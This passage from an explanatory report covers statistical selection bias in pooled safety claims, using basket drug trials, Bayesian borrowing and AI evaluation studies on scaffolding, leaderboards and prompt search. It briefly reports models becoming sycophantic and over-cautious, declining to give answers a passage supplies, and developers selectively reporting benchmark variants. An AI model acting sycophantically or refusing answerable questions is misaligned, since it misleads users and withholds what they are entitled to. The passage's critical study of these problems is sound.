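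Across all possible results, the upper bound falls below 5% about 57% of the time, when it should do so at most 5% of the time. The figure is close to the 55% in the earlier table because an upper bound below the tolerance is equivalent to a significant pooled test. The small difference comes from counting whole failures instead of using the normal approximation. If the developer ran 100 fresh prompts in each of the four languages, the expected result would be 20 failures in 400, with an upper bound of about 7.2%.

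When an analyst picks something for its good result, its true value tends to be worse than that result. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (León and Anderson, 2026) describes it in clinical trials where investigators search the data for a group of patients with an unusually large effect. The estimate for that group is too extreme, and the ordinary confidence interval misses the true effect too often. Careful estimation within each group does not prevent this, because the overestimate comes from searching across groups and reporting the largest effect. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes top-ranked leaderboard models among the winners whose scores need correcting.

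### Why a larger test does not remove the error

Larger samples remove most of the bias in the pooled estimate. If the developer in the last example used 10,000 prompts per language instead of 100, and kept every language with an observed rate below 5%, the pooled rate would average about 4.8%. The bias would shrink from two percentage points to less than 0.2.

The test's error rate, however, does not shrink. Going from a hundred prompts to ten thousand reduces the lucky margin tenfold, but it also makes the confidence interval ten times narrower. The test depends on the ratio of the two, so the number of prompts does not appear in 2α − α². When the true rate is exactly at the tolerance, Z has the same distribution for a hundred prompts as for a million, and half of all languages will look better than the tolerance in either case. The larger test gives a more precise estimate but is just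 as likely to be wrong about which side of the tolerance the model is on.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) relies on the same fact in studying experiments that compare two versions of a product. The paper divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error. If the versions are equally good, this scaled difference is pure noise, and its typical size does not depend on the number of participants. If one version is better, the scaled difference grows in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so a large enough experiment will tell them apart.

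More prompts therefore help when the true rates are away from the tolerance. With 10,000 prompts, a language with a true rate of 6% is more than four standard errors above a tolerance of 5%, and is almost always pruned. With 100 prompts, it is kept 28% of the time. A larger test narrows the range of failure rates where selection causes problems, and a developer whose contexts are all either clearly safe or clearly unsafe could prune on the results without much risk. Berman and colleagues found something similar in simulated experiments with 20 to 100 participants. The winner's uncorrected average was the least biased estimate when the two versions differed greatly, and corrections were useful mainly when the versions were alike. But the developer doesn't know beforehand how far the true rates are from the tolerance, and both a safe context and an unsafe one that did well by chance can produce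 an observed rate a little below it.

### The general theory of inference after selection

Statisticians have studied the problem in these three examples since at least the 1960s, mostly in regression, where analysts choose which variables to include after looking at the data. The guarantee of an ordinary 95% confidence interval applies to a fixed question. If someone repeated the study many times and asked that question each time, the interval would contain the true answer in 95% of the repetitions. When analysts use the data to choose the question, the question may change between repetitions, and the guarantee no longer covers the procedure they followed. Statisticians have proposed several replacement guarantees, which differ in what they protect.

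*Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) widens confidence intervals until all of them, for every model the analyst might have chosen, are likely to be right at once. The guarantee therefore holds even if nobody can say how the analyst chose. The selection can be formal, by an algorithm, or informal, by looking at plots. It can also be post hoc, such as dropping a variable because its benefit turned out too small to justify the cost of collecting it. An exact correction for a particular selection rule is possible only if the analyst writes the rule down beforehand, covers every eventuality and then follows it strictly. Berk and colleagues think this is unrealistic for most data analysis, except in well-run clinical trials.

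Intervals that allow for every selection rule are usually wider than any one rule requires. Ten languages make 1,023 possible pools. The crudest way to cover them all, a *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% error allowance equally among them, and a pool without failures would then need 988 prompts instead of 299 to support a failure rate below 1%. Berk and colleagues' method, which is for regression, widens intervals less but must also allow for many possible selections. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* that a symmetrically widened interval stays centred on the biased estimate, so it has to be wide enough to reach the true value from there. In their comparison for the winner's curse, even the narrowest interval of this kind that could theoretically work was wider on average than one that corrected for the selection directly.

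Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) take that more direct route in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, on the principle that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked". They define the *selective type I error* as the chance that a test rejects a true null hypothesis, given that the analyst runs the test. In their example, scientists measure many quantities, each with a standard error of 1, and test only those whose estimates are more than 1 away from zero. If the true value is zero, the estimate is more than 1 away 32% of the time, and beyond the usual cut-off of 1.96 in 5% of cases. The selective type I error is therefore 5% divided by 32%, or 16%. Raising the cut-off to 2.41 brings it back to 5%.

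The correction treats the selection as already known, so it no longer counts as evidence. In the example with a true rate of 5%, the developer kept four languages because each had four failures or fewer. The corrected analysis therefore uses only where each result fell between zero and four. If the four languages share one true rate, the corrected 95% upper bound for 12 failures in 400 prompts is about 12.5%, compared with 4.8% before the correction. It is also much higher than the 7.2% the developer could expect from 400 fresh prompts, because choosing the languages used up most of the information in the original prompts. Fithian and colleagues show the same pattern for a single measurement, where a result just past the selection threshold gets a very wide interval and one far past it gets almost the ordinary interval.

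This correction cannot help with the list of clean languages. A language is listed if it has no failures in 300 prompts, and that same result is the only evidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Every listed language therefore passes the test, so the selective error for a language at the tolerance is 100%. Once the analyst sets aside the information used for selection, the result is the same whatever the true rate, so only new data can provide evidence about the language.

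If the results used in an ordinary test played no part in choosing the question, the test has the same error as if the analyst had fixed the question in advance. Fresh data therefore satisfy Fithian and colleagues' principle without any special calculation. Pruning on outside data carries no penalty in a basket trial for the same reason.

In 2005, the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed a more lenient standard that limits the *false coverage rate*, the average share of reported intervals that miss the true value. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) explains that a set of intervals which are all likely to be right together also meets this standard, but that the reverse is not true. Benjamini and Yekutieli's original method widens each interval more when the analyst reports a smaller share of the candidates. If the analyst lists one language out of twenty,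 the 5% error allowance is divided by twenty to give 0.25%, and the upper bound for 300 clean prompts rises from 1% to about 2%. In the example where all twenty languages have a true rate of 1%, the corrected statement about a single listed language would be true.

If all twenty languages make the list, the correction disappears. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) objects that analysts therefore have an incentive to select as much as possible, since doing so gives them more intervals and narrower ones. A developer could loosen the standard for a doubtful language by adding languages where the model is obviously safe. An average can also hide a high error rate on one question behind a low rate on another. Fithian and colleagues illustrate this with a study that reports on red meat 90% of the time and on statins otherwise. If the error rate is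 2% for red meat and 30% for statins, the overall rate is 4.8%, which looks acceptable, but readers interested in statins are misled far more often. Someone who uses a model in the one language where the list tends to be wrong would be misled in the same way.

Using data twice is not always a mistake. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* criticises the general claim that it invalidates inference, and cites a narrower definition by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, under which using the same data for selection and analysis is a problem when the test statistic is not independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. A developer who drops languages because their translations were incomplete, without regard to the failure counts, need not bias the results for the others. Cheng and colleagues even let the analyst use results to shrink a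 group of patients repeatedly, provided that each decision uses only results from patients already outside the group. The results inside remain *untarnished*, and the analyst can test them as if the group had been fixed in advance. Ordinary pruning breaks this condition because a developer has to look at every language's failures to decide which languages to keep.

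## Does a good pooled result show that every context in the pool is good?

Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of prompts in each of four languages and on 4% in a fifth. Its average failure rate is (4 × 0.5 + 4) / 5, or 1.2%, below a tolerance of 2%. The pooled claim is true, and the developer has left no language out, but the model fails at twice the tolerated rate in the fifth language.

A larger test doesn't help. With 300 prompts in each language, a pooled test at the 5% level allows 20 failures in 1,500, and this model passes about 73% of the time. With 1,000 prompts in each language, it passes almost every time, which is correct because its average failure rate is below 2%.

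If the developer tests each language separately, the fifth will almost certainly fail, because a test with 300 prompts allows one failure and the model will have about 12 in that language. But good languages often fail separate tests too. A language with a 0.5% failure rate passes only 56% of the time, so all four good languages pass only about 10% of the time. Pooling avoids this problem without more data.

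The average also sets only a loose limit on the failure rate of the worst context. If *k* contexts have equal weight and their average failure rate is below the tolerance *t*, one of them can have a failure rate of almost *k* × *t*, provided the others never fail. With a tolerance of 2%, that is 10% for five languages and 40% for twenty. Each clean context that a developer adds to the pool raises the failure rate that another context can have while the average stays below the tolerance.

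### Approving a drug where it does nothing

Pruning often misses some of the bad members it is meant to remove before the final test. He et al. call an indication *active* if the drug works there and *inactive* if it doesn't. The original basket design controls errors only under the global null, so a positive result counts as correct if at least one indication in the pool is active, even if all the others are inactive.

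Suppose the drug works in three of six indications, and so well that the pooled test nearly always succeeds. With an interim threshold of 0.3, at least one of the three inactive indications stays in the pool in 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, of trials. About two in three successful trials would then include a disease that the drug does not treat. The original design relies on regulators to notice this when they review the results for each indication. He et al. examined whether the design could limit such errors by itself and reported that it could not with acceptable power, but they gave no figures.

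In their variant, if the pooled test is positive, the investigators also test each surviving indication on its own final data, and only those that pass can go forward for approval. An inactive indication therefore has to get through the interim test, the pooled test and its own final test. The individual tests are fairly lax, with thresholds between 5% and 40%. He and colleagues compare the procedure to DNA copying, where several rounds of light proofreading catch errors more efficiently than one very strict round.

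To measure the error, let *g* be the number of active indications, and let α_net(*g*) be the chance that the pooled test is positive and at least one inactive indication passes its own test. Since nobody knows *g*, the family-wise error rate is the worst case:

FWER = the largest value of α_net(*g*), for *g* = 0 to *k*

Statisticians call this *strong control*, because the limit has to hold whichever indications are active. The limit that He and colleagues chose is 0.025*k*, because that is roughly the chance that *k* separate trials, each with an error rate of 2.5%, would produce at least one false positive.

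The variant therefore only has to match separate trials. With four indications, the limit allows up to one trial in ten to end with the drug approved for a disease where it is useless. The rule also becomes meaningless as the number of contexts grows. If a developer tested twenty languages at the 5% level and applied the same rule, the limit would be 20 × 5%, or 100%. The earlier list of languages with no failures would satisfy it, despite having a 63% chance of containing a false entry.

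### What the extra test costs

He and colleagues used simulation to find designs that met the limit. They considered trials with three to six indications and drugs that cut the event rate by 20% to 50% where they work. For each combination, they varied the planned size of the trial, the interim threshold, the threshold for the individual tests and the rule for giving extra patients to the surviving indications, which gave 768 designs. They simulated each design 10,000 times for every possible number of active indications.

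To qualify, a design had to keep the error within 0.025*k* in all of these cases, estimate the drug's effect with a bias below 10%, and produce 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect more than 90% of the time. He and colleagues then picked the most efficient qualifying designs, meaning those that found the most active indications per patient. Choosing designs by their simulated results is itself a kind of selection, but it can't have mattered much here, because with 10,000 runs the standard error of an error rate near 7.5% is about a quarter of a percentage point.

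The error was usually highest when about half the indications were active, which He and colleagues attributed to the mixture being most uneven at that point. A false approval requires both an inactive indication and a positive pooled test. If the drug works nowhere, the pooled test usually fails, and if it works everywhere, there is no inactive indication to approve. In between, the active indications make the pooled test succeed, and the inactive ones still in the pool are approved with them. A wrong approval is therefore usually more likely in a mixed pool than under the global null, which α* is designed for.

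Controlling this error reduces power. In the designs that He and colleagues recommend, an active indication has a 63% to 72% chance of approval when all the indications are active, compared with 90% in a conventional trial. These figures are somewhat favourable because He and colleagues recommended only designs with power above 60% for each indication. Such designs existed for three and four indications but not for five or six.

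The gain in efficiency depends on the comparison:

| Gain in efficiency, with at most one inactive indication | Three indications | Four indications |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with separate trials at 90% power | 61–78% | 65–92% |
| Compared with separate trials at the same, lower power | 21–29% | 20–38% |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because a sponsor can make any trial more efficient by accepting less power. It shows a useful gain, but a small one compared with the 200% to 500% that He and colleagues estimate for the original design from a worked example. Most of the original design's gain came from not having to show that the drug works in each disease.

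Three or four indications work best because with fewer there is little to pool, and with more there are too many mixtures of active and inactive indications to guard against. The method fails in the five-indication trial described earlier, which had a strict interim threshold of 0.05 and was designed for a drug that halves the event rate where it works. He and colleagues needed a very strict interim test to keep inactive indications out, but it also removed many active ones. Across their five-indication designs, efficiency ranged from 36% below to 66% above that of separate trials with the same power, even when at most one indication was inactive.

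Sponsors can make correct approvals more likely by choosing the indications well. In the recommended designs, 86% to 93% of approvals were correct when only one indication was active, and 98% were correct when all but one were active. He and colleagues therefore advise against using the method on a miscellaneous collection of diseases. They want laboratory and phase 2 evidence for each indication where possible, and ideally one indication that an ordinary phase 3 trial has already confirmed.

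### Whether regulators should require it

Regulators had not yet decided in 2021, when He and colleagues wrote, whether a basket trial must control the error for each indication. In 2020, Collignon and colleagues, a group with past or present ties to the European Medicines Agency and other European health authorities, had argued that patients with different cancers are different populations, so even similar results across them may be hard to interpret clinically. He and colleagues gathered from informal conversations with regulators that some trials might need to control the error for each indication. The failure of vemurafenib in bowel cancer is a good argument for doing so.

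The counterargument is that ordinary trials don't meet this standard either. A phase 3 trial in lung cancer includes patients who differ in age, sex and tumour genetics, and some of these groups may not benefit. Regulators look at such subgroups informally but don't usually ask for control of the family-wise error rate across them. According to He and colleagues, a basket trial merely reverses the usual classification, so that the mutation defines the disease and the organ defines the subgroup. In their view, nobody has proved that differences between organs matter more than the many other differences between patients.

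Some people making this argument, including Beckman and Chen, also designed the original trial and would benefit from the looser standard. The argument is still a fair reply to anyone who thinks basket trials are uniquely lax. But it doesn't show that a pooled result is good enough for a patient with bowel cancer, who would want to know whether the drug works in bowel cancer. He and colleagues accept that control by indication is necessary unless there is a strong scientific reason to pool. They quote with approval Collignon's definition of a homogeneous group, which also rests on clinical characteristics and scientific evidence. The two sides mostly differ over how much evidence is enough, and sponsors have to ask the regulator before they choose a design.

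For a model card, the equivalent would be a reason other than the pooled results to expect similar failure rates across the pooled languages.

### Letting contexts borrow from each other

Separate tests waste data if the contexts are alike, and full pooling hides the differences if they are not. Many statisticians prefer something in between, a *Bayesian hierarchical model*, in which the estimate for each context depends partly on its own results and partly on everyone else's. In a basket trial, let *pᵢ* be the response rate in indication *i*. The usual model puts the rates on the log-odds scale and treats them as draws from a common normal distribution:

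θᵢ = log(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)), with θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

Here μ is the common mean and σ measures how much the indications differ. If σ is close to 0, the model amounts to complete pooling, and if σ is very large, it amounts to a separate analysis of each indication. In practice the analyst estimates μ and σ from the data, with some help from prior assumptions. Given their values, the estimate for one indication is roughly

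*w* × (its own log-odds) + (1 − *w*) × μ, where *w* = σ² / (σ² + *s*²)

and *s* is the standard error of its own log-odds. The less data an indication has, the larger *s* is, and the further its estimate moves towards the common mean.

The same method would work for failure rates. Suppose the typical language has a failure rate of 1%, σ is 0.5, and one language has four failures in 100 prompts. Then *w* is about 0.49, and the estimate for that language drops from 4% to about 2%. With 40 failures in 1,000 prompts, *w* is 0.91 and the estimate is about 3.5%. The reduced estimate is closer to the truth if the language is like the others and its extra failures were due to chance, but it makes the model look safer than it is if the model really is worse in that language.

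In a drug trial, the pull towards the mean makes inactive indications look better when others are active. In *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020), Jin, Riviere and colleagues cite Freidlin and Korn, who pointed out in 2013 that this can greatly raise the rate of false positives for the inactive indications. As an example of how much indications can differ, they give MyPathway, a cancer study that found very different response rates to one drug combination among tumours with the same HER2 abnormality.

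Simulations by Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, show the size of the problem. They modelled a trial with five indications and 13 patients in each, where the response rate was 15% if the drug didn't work and 45% if it did. They declared the drug effective in an indication if the probability that its response rate exceeded 15% was above a cut-off. Like α*, the cut-off was calibrated at the global null, so that each indication had a 10% error rate when the drug worked nowhere.

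When the drug worked in one indication, the hierarchical model gave a false positive for each of the others 16.9% of the time. When the drug worked in two, three or four, the false positive rate was between 21.6% and 42.1%. Separate analyses do not have this problem, because the results in one indication do not affect the conclusion about another.

Daniells and colleagues also reanalysed the vemurafenib trial, in which none of the ten patients with bowel cancer had responded. Analysing these patients separately gave an estimated response rate of 0.9% and a 0.8% probability that the true rate was above 15%. The hierarchical model gave an estimate of 9.7% and a probability of 26%. That would not be enough to declare the drug effective, but the increase in both figures came entirely from the results of patients with other cancers.

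### Models that borrow less

Statisticians have since tried to borrow only between indications that resemble each other. The best-known attempt is EXNEX, short for exchangeability–nonexchangeability. Each indication either shares information with the rest or is analyzed alone, and the analyst gives each possibility a starting probability, often 50%, which is then updated with the data. In simulations by Daniells and colleagues, the error rate under EXNEX was 11.8% with one active indication and 16.1% with four. These rates are much lower than under the ordinary hierarchical model, but above the 10% target, because the data shifted the starting probabilities too little to prevent borrowing for inactive indications.

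Another model links σ to a measure of how much the observed results differ, so one clear outlier stops nearly all the borrowing. It kept the error down but often had less power than separate analyses. Averaging over all the ways of grouping the indications gave much higher error rates when several were active. Daniells and colleagues propose a modified EXNEX that first sets aside any indication whose response rate is too far from all the others, then lets the rest borrow according to how similar they are. In its strictest version, an indication can borrow only if its observed response rate exactly matches another's. This held the error to 11.2% at worst, but when the drug worked in every indication, power was 89.8%, compared with 88.0% for separate analyses, so little of the advantage of borrowing remained.

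Jin and colleagues describe another method, by Liu and others, which tests whether the indications are all alike and borrows information between them only if the test does not reject this. Jin and colleagues object that one different indication is no reason to analyse all of them separately. The test can also err in the other direction, because with a dozen patients per indication it can easily miss a large difference. In Jin and colleagues' own model, each pair of indications has its own correlation, which depends on how similar their results are. They found that the model had similar power to EXNEX or Liu's method and could potentially control false positives substantially better.

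These comparisons can make borrowing look worse than it is, because a fixed scenario with one or two inactive indications brings out its weakness. Daniells and colleagues also ran 20,000 simulated trials in which each indication's true response rate was random, with an equal chance of being low (0–15%) or high (35–50%):

| Method | Active indications found | Trials with at least one false positive | Trials with all five conclusions right |
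|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analyses | 81.5% | 5.7% | 57.6% |
| Hierarchical model | 87.5% | 11.7% | 63.1% |
| EXNEX | 86.0% | 7.9% | 63.6% |
| Modified EXNEX, strictest version | 83.9% | 6.8% | 61.2% |

Borrowing is an improvement if judged by the last column, because the hierarchical model gave five correct conclusions more often than separate analyses did. But it also produced twice as many trials with a false positive. That tradeoff may be acceptable in an early drug trial, where missing a useful drug does harm and later trials can catch a false positive. It is harder to accept for a safety claim, because there may be no later test before people use the AI model.

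### Averages over models and benchmarks

A large AI evaluation shows how much a pooled safety score can hide. Many companies run a language model inside a *scaffold*, software that calls the model several times, gives it tools or splits its task into parts. Safety benchmarks usually test the model by itself. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether scaffolds change the results, using the versions of six leading models that were available in February 2026. The study compared direct prompting with three scaffolds:

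- ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools
- a multi-agent set-up, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer
- map-reduce, in which the model breaks the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and then combines the answers

Gringras used four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth tests for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user seems to hold. Gringras scored and analysed 60,112 responses, having registered the hypotheses and most of the analysis in advance.

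The registered plan included an equivalence test, which works like a non-inferiority comparison but with a margin on both sides, here two percentage points. Direct prompting produced safe answers 75.9% of the time. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each scored 0.8 points lower and passed the test. Map-reduce scored 7.3 points lower, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

A company that read only the pooled results might conclude that it could add a critic to any of these models without affecting safety. The results for each model do not support that:

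| Change in safe answers, in percentage points | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| All models | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Under the multi-agent scaffold, two models did nearly four points worse and one did nearly four points better. Gringras also repeated the equivalence test for each benchmark, and the scaffold passed on only one of the four. It improved truthfulness by 4.1 points, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the BBQ questions whose passages contain the answer.

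That fall probably reflects too much caution rather than more prejudice. When Gringras told models in a follow-up experiment to review their answers aggressively for bias, they became much more likely to say that the answer could not be determined, even when the passage gave it. Whether this counts as a safety failure depends on what the model is for, and anyone who averages over benchmarks makes that judgment without discussing it.

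The size of a pooled effect also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered the score by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and about 8 on BBQ, raised it by 8.4 on the refusal benchmark, and left sycophancy almost unchanged. TruthfulQA and BBQ have the most questions, so they have the most weight in the pooled figure. If the benchmarks were weighted equally, the pooled drop would be a little under five points instead of 7.3.

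### Opposite effects on the same questions

Sycophancy is the clearest case of an average that is close to almost none of the results it combines. The table gives the share of answers in which the model resisted the user's opinion. It leaves out Gemini because the wrong version of Gemini was used for those questions by mistake.

| Model | Direct prompting | Map-reduce | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
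| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The pooled change of 0.4 points is not statistically significant, but it also failed the equivalence test, so even the average does not show that map-reduce is harmless here. For the two models at the extremes, the pooled figure is wrong by about 17 and 18 points.

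The winner's curse can't explain much of these two results, even though they are the most striking in a large table. Gringras compared 69 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold with direct prompting, and the largest of 69 random changes would usually be two or three standard errors. With about 500 questions per model, the standard error of each change is roughly three points, so the fall for Opus is more than five standard errors and the rise for Llama is more than seven.

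The reason the models moved in opposite directions is less clear. In map-reduce, the model writes its own sub-questions, which sometimes mention the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus did this for about half the questions and Llama for about a quarter. Across all five models, answers were sycophantic 74.6% of the time when the sub-questions mentioned these and 60.3% when they did not. Gringras found this association after the fact, and it may have other causes. The scores also became more alike, with four of the five models ending between 29.8% and 33.4%, so how the scaffold processed the questions may have mattered more than which model answered them.

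### How much of the fall is about safety

Gringras warns against reading the 7.3 points as a loss of safety in the models themselves. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually drops the answer options when it splits a question. In a check of 150 map-reduce runs, the options appeared in 75 of the original questions but in no more than five of the sub-questions at any position. The model received the options again only when it combined the answers.

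To see how much this mattered, Gringras put the options back into every sub-question for 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none for Llama. A company using map-reduce in this form would still get the worse answers, but could avoid many of them by passing on the full question.

Scores differed between question formats even without map-reduce. In a separate experiment with 220 questions and five models, open-ended versions gave higher safety scores than multiple-choice versions of the same questions, by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy, but scores 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These gaps may partly reflect the marking, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras found that the marking method used in an earlier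 version of the paper, an automatic search for refusal phrases, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

Gringras also departed from the registered plan by adding the sycophancy questions after discovering that the original set tested factual knowledge about AI, adding a sixth model, changing the main statistical model, and mistakenly giving scaffolded answers a lower length limit than planned. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was one of the models tested. Without Opus, the pooled effect of map-reduce is −5.6 points instead of −7.3, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. None of this accounts for the opposite movements on sycophancy, where a program marked every answer against the same key. Another team should still repeat the test with software built independently of the models being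 tested.

Gringras also estimated how reliable a single safety score over the four benchmarks would be. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The combined score could therefore be nearly useless or quite good, and Gringras concludes that nobody should use such a score alone to decide whether to release a model.

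## Has selection after seeing results been shown to distort AI evaluations?

Researchers have measured this distortion when people choose among AI models and, less clearly, among prompts, but apparently no published study has measured it when people choose contexts for a safety claim. The existing measurements are of accuracy, not failure rates. They show how large the winner's curse can be on real AI tests, but not how much false assurance model cards contain.

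### Overstated scores at the top of leaderboards

The model at the top of a benchmark leaderboard is usually good, but it has probably also been lucky in the choice of tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?* ("SOTA" means "state of the art"), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the contribution of luck on 14 benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Its leaderboard had 173 entries, many of them a model combined with a particular scaffold, and two tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.90 percentage points too high. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points.

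Nobody knows the models' true scores, so the estimate treats the 500 tasks as if they were the whole truth and simulates smaller tests:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, and rank all the entries on them.
2. Take the winner, and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the small test. The difference is the winner's luck in that draw.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
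4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 500 tasks vary less than scores on 268.

Statisticians call this an *m-out-of-N bootstrap*, because each simulated test uses *m* of the *N* tasks. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, which gives too much weight to small gaps between models on the original 500 tasks, since those gaps may be due to luck. In a smaller draw, chance differences overwhelm small gaps but not large ones, so closely matched models each win some of the time, as they might on new tasks.

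The estimates vary widely between benchmarks. The last column of the table counts the models that the data cannot clearly separate from the leader.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Overstatement of the top score, in points | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
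| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 1.50 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |

The overstatement exceeds one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. It is largest on the two with only 50 tasks, but it also depends on the size of the top model's lead. Tau2 Telecom has only 114 tasks, but one model leads clearly, so luck had little to do with which model came first.

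### Checking the estimate on tasks held back

Xu and colleagues also measured the overstatement more directly. They split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, ranked the models on one half, and scored the winner on the other. The second half played no part in choosing the winner, so the average drop in the winner's score from the first half to the second measures the overstatement. Over 200 random splits of each of the 14 benchmarks, the winner's first-half score was 2.38 points too high on average. After they applied the bootstrap correction to the first half, the average error was 0.73 points.

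The 2.38-point figure is for tests half the usual size. Halving a test makes the bias about √2 times larger when the leading models are closely matched, so the bias on the full benchmarks would be roughly 1.7 points. The 14 bootstrap estimates average about 1.3 points, which is close to this but perhaps slightly low.

This is good evidence that the winner's curse affects real leaderboards, because the split doesn't depend on assumptions about how the models' scores are distributed. It is weaker evidence that the correction works for any single score. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where Xu and colleagues knew the true scores, the correction reduced the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. But the typical error in a winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction removes the average bias and leaves most of the random variation.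 The correction can also be too large. When one simulated model truly scored 50% and another 60%, it subtracted about 0.18 points from the winner's score, although the overstatement was below 0.01 points.

The estimates account only for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains. Xu and colleagues note that developers can add further bias by training on the benchmark's questions, submitting repeatedly and adjusting to the results, or reporting selectively.

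### Testing variants privately and publishing one

The best-known accusation of selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which members of the public compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers could test several private variants of a model there and make public only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. The selection here is among versions of a model, and outsiders don't see the rejected versions.

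Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to show that luck alone could raise a rating, and the copies' ratings differed by about 17 points. They also simulated choosing the best of several variants and found much larger gains. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but others came from universities and non-profit research institutes.

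The leaderboard's operators replied that every developer could submit models for testing, and that one developer choosing to submit more was not unfair to the others. They also called the simulation flawed. They have a point, because variants of a model can differ in quality, and a developer who releases the one users like best has made a better product. A simulation that counts the whole gain as distortion therefore exaggerates the problem. The identical copies are better evidence, since any difference in their scores must be due to chance, but there is only one pair. The bias in a published rating also depends on how many of its votes came before the developer's choice, since later votes could not have influenced that choice.

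### Choosing the best of many prompts

A developer can also keep the model fixed and search for the prompts, or the small programs that call the model, that make it score best. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of search in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*.

In the first simulation, all candidates were equally good, with a true score of about 59.6%, and were tested on the same 500 questions. One developer tried between 3 and 50 candidates and reported the best score, while a rival always tried three.

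| Candidates tried | Overstatement of the best score, in points | How often this developer beat the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94% |

The developer who searched harder nearly always won, even though its model was no better. In a similar simulation, an ordinary 95% confidence interval around the best of 50 scores contained the true value only 49% of the time, and every interval that missed was too high. These figures are probably close to a worst case, because real prompts for one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions more than the simulated prompts did, which leaves less room for luck.

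The experiments with real models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tested 176 combinations of 11 open-weight models, two subjects (mathematics and law) from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, two automatic search methods and four budgets. For each combination, the search produced a shortlist of prompts, which they scored on questions the search had not used. The simplest approach is to report the highest of these scores.

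Their alternative, called SIREN, splits the questions in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set each prompt's weight and the other half to score the weighted mixture, then it averages the ten results. The highest score exceeded the value that SIREN is designed to estimate by 1.01 to 3.06 points on average, depending on the subject and the search method.

Most of that gap may come from how SIREN defines its target rather than from the winner's curse. SIREN's main version gives a prompt that scores 40% only about a tenth more weight than one that scores 30%, so its target is close to the average score of the whole shortlist. The best prompt would beat that average even without luck. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues instead compare each method with its own target. The average error of the highest score is then only 0.22 points, about the same size as SIREN's, and the two methods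 are equally good at detecting whether the search improved on the default prompt.

The smaller figure is probably too low, however, because Zhang and colleagues treated the observed table of scores as the true one. Their calculation therefore leaves out any luck that had already inflated the best prompt's score in that table. The true overstatement probably lies between the two sets of figures.

### Which benchmarks count towards a ranking

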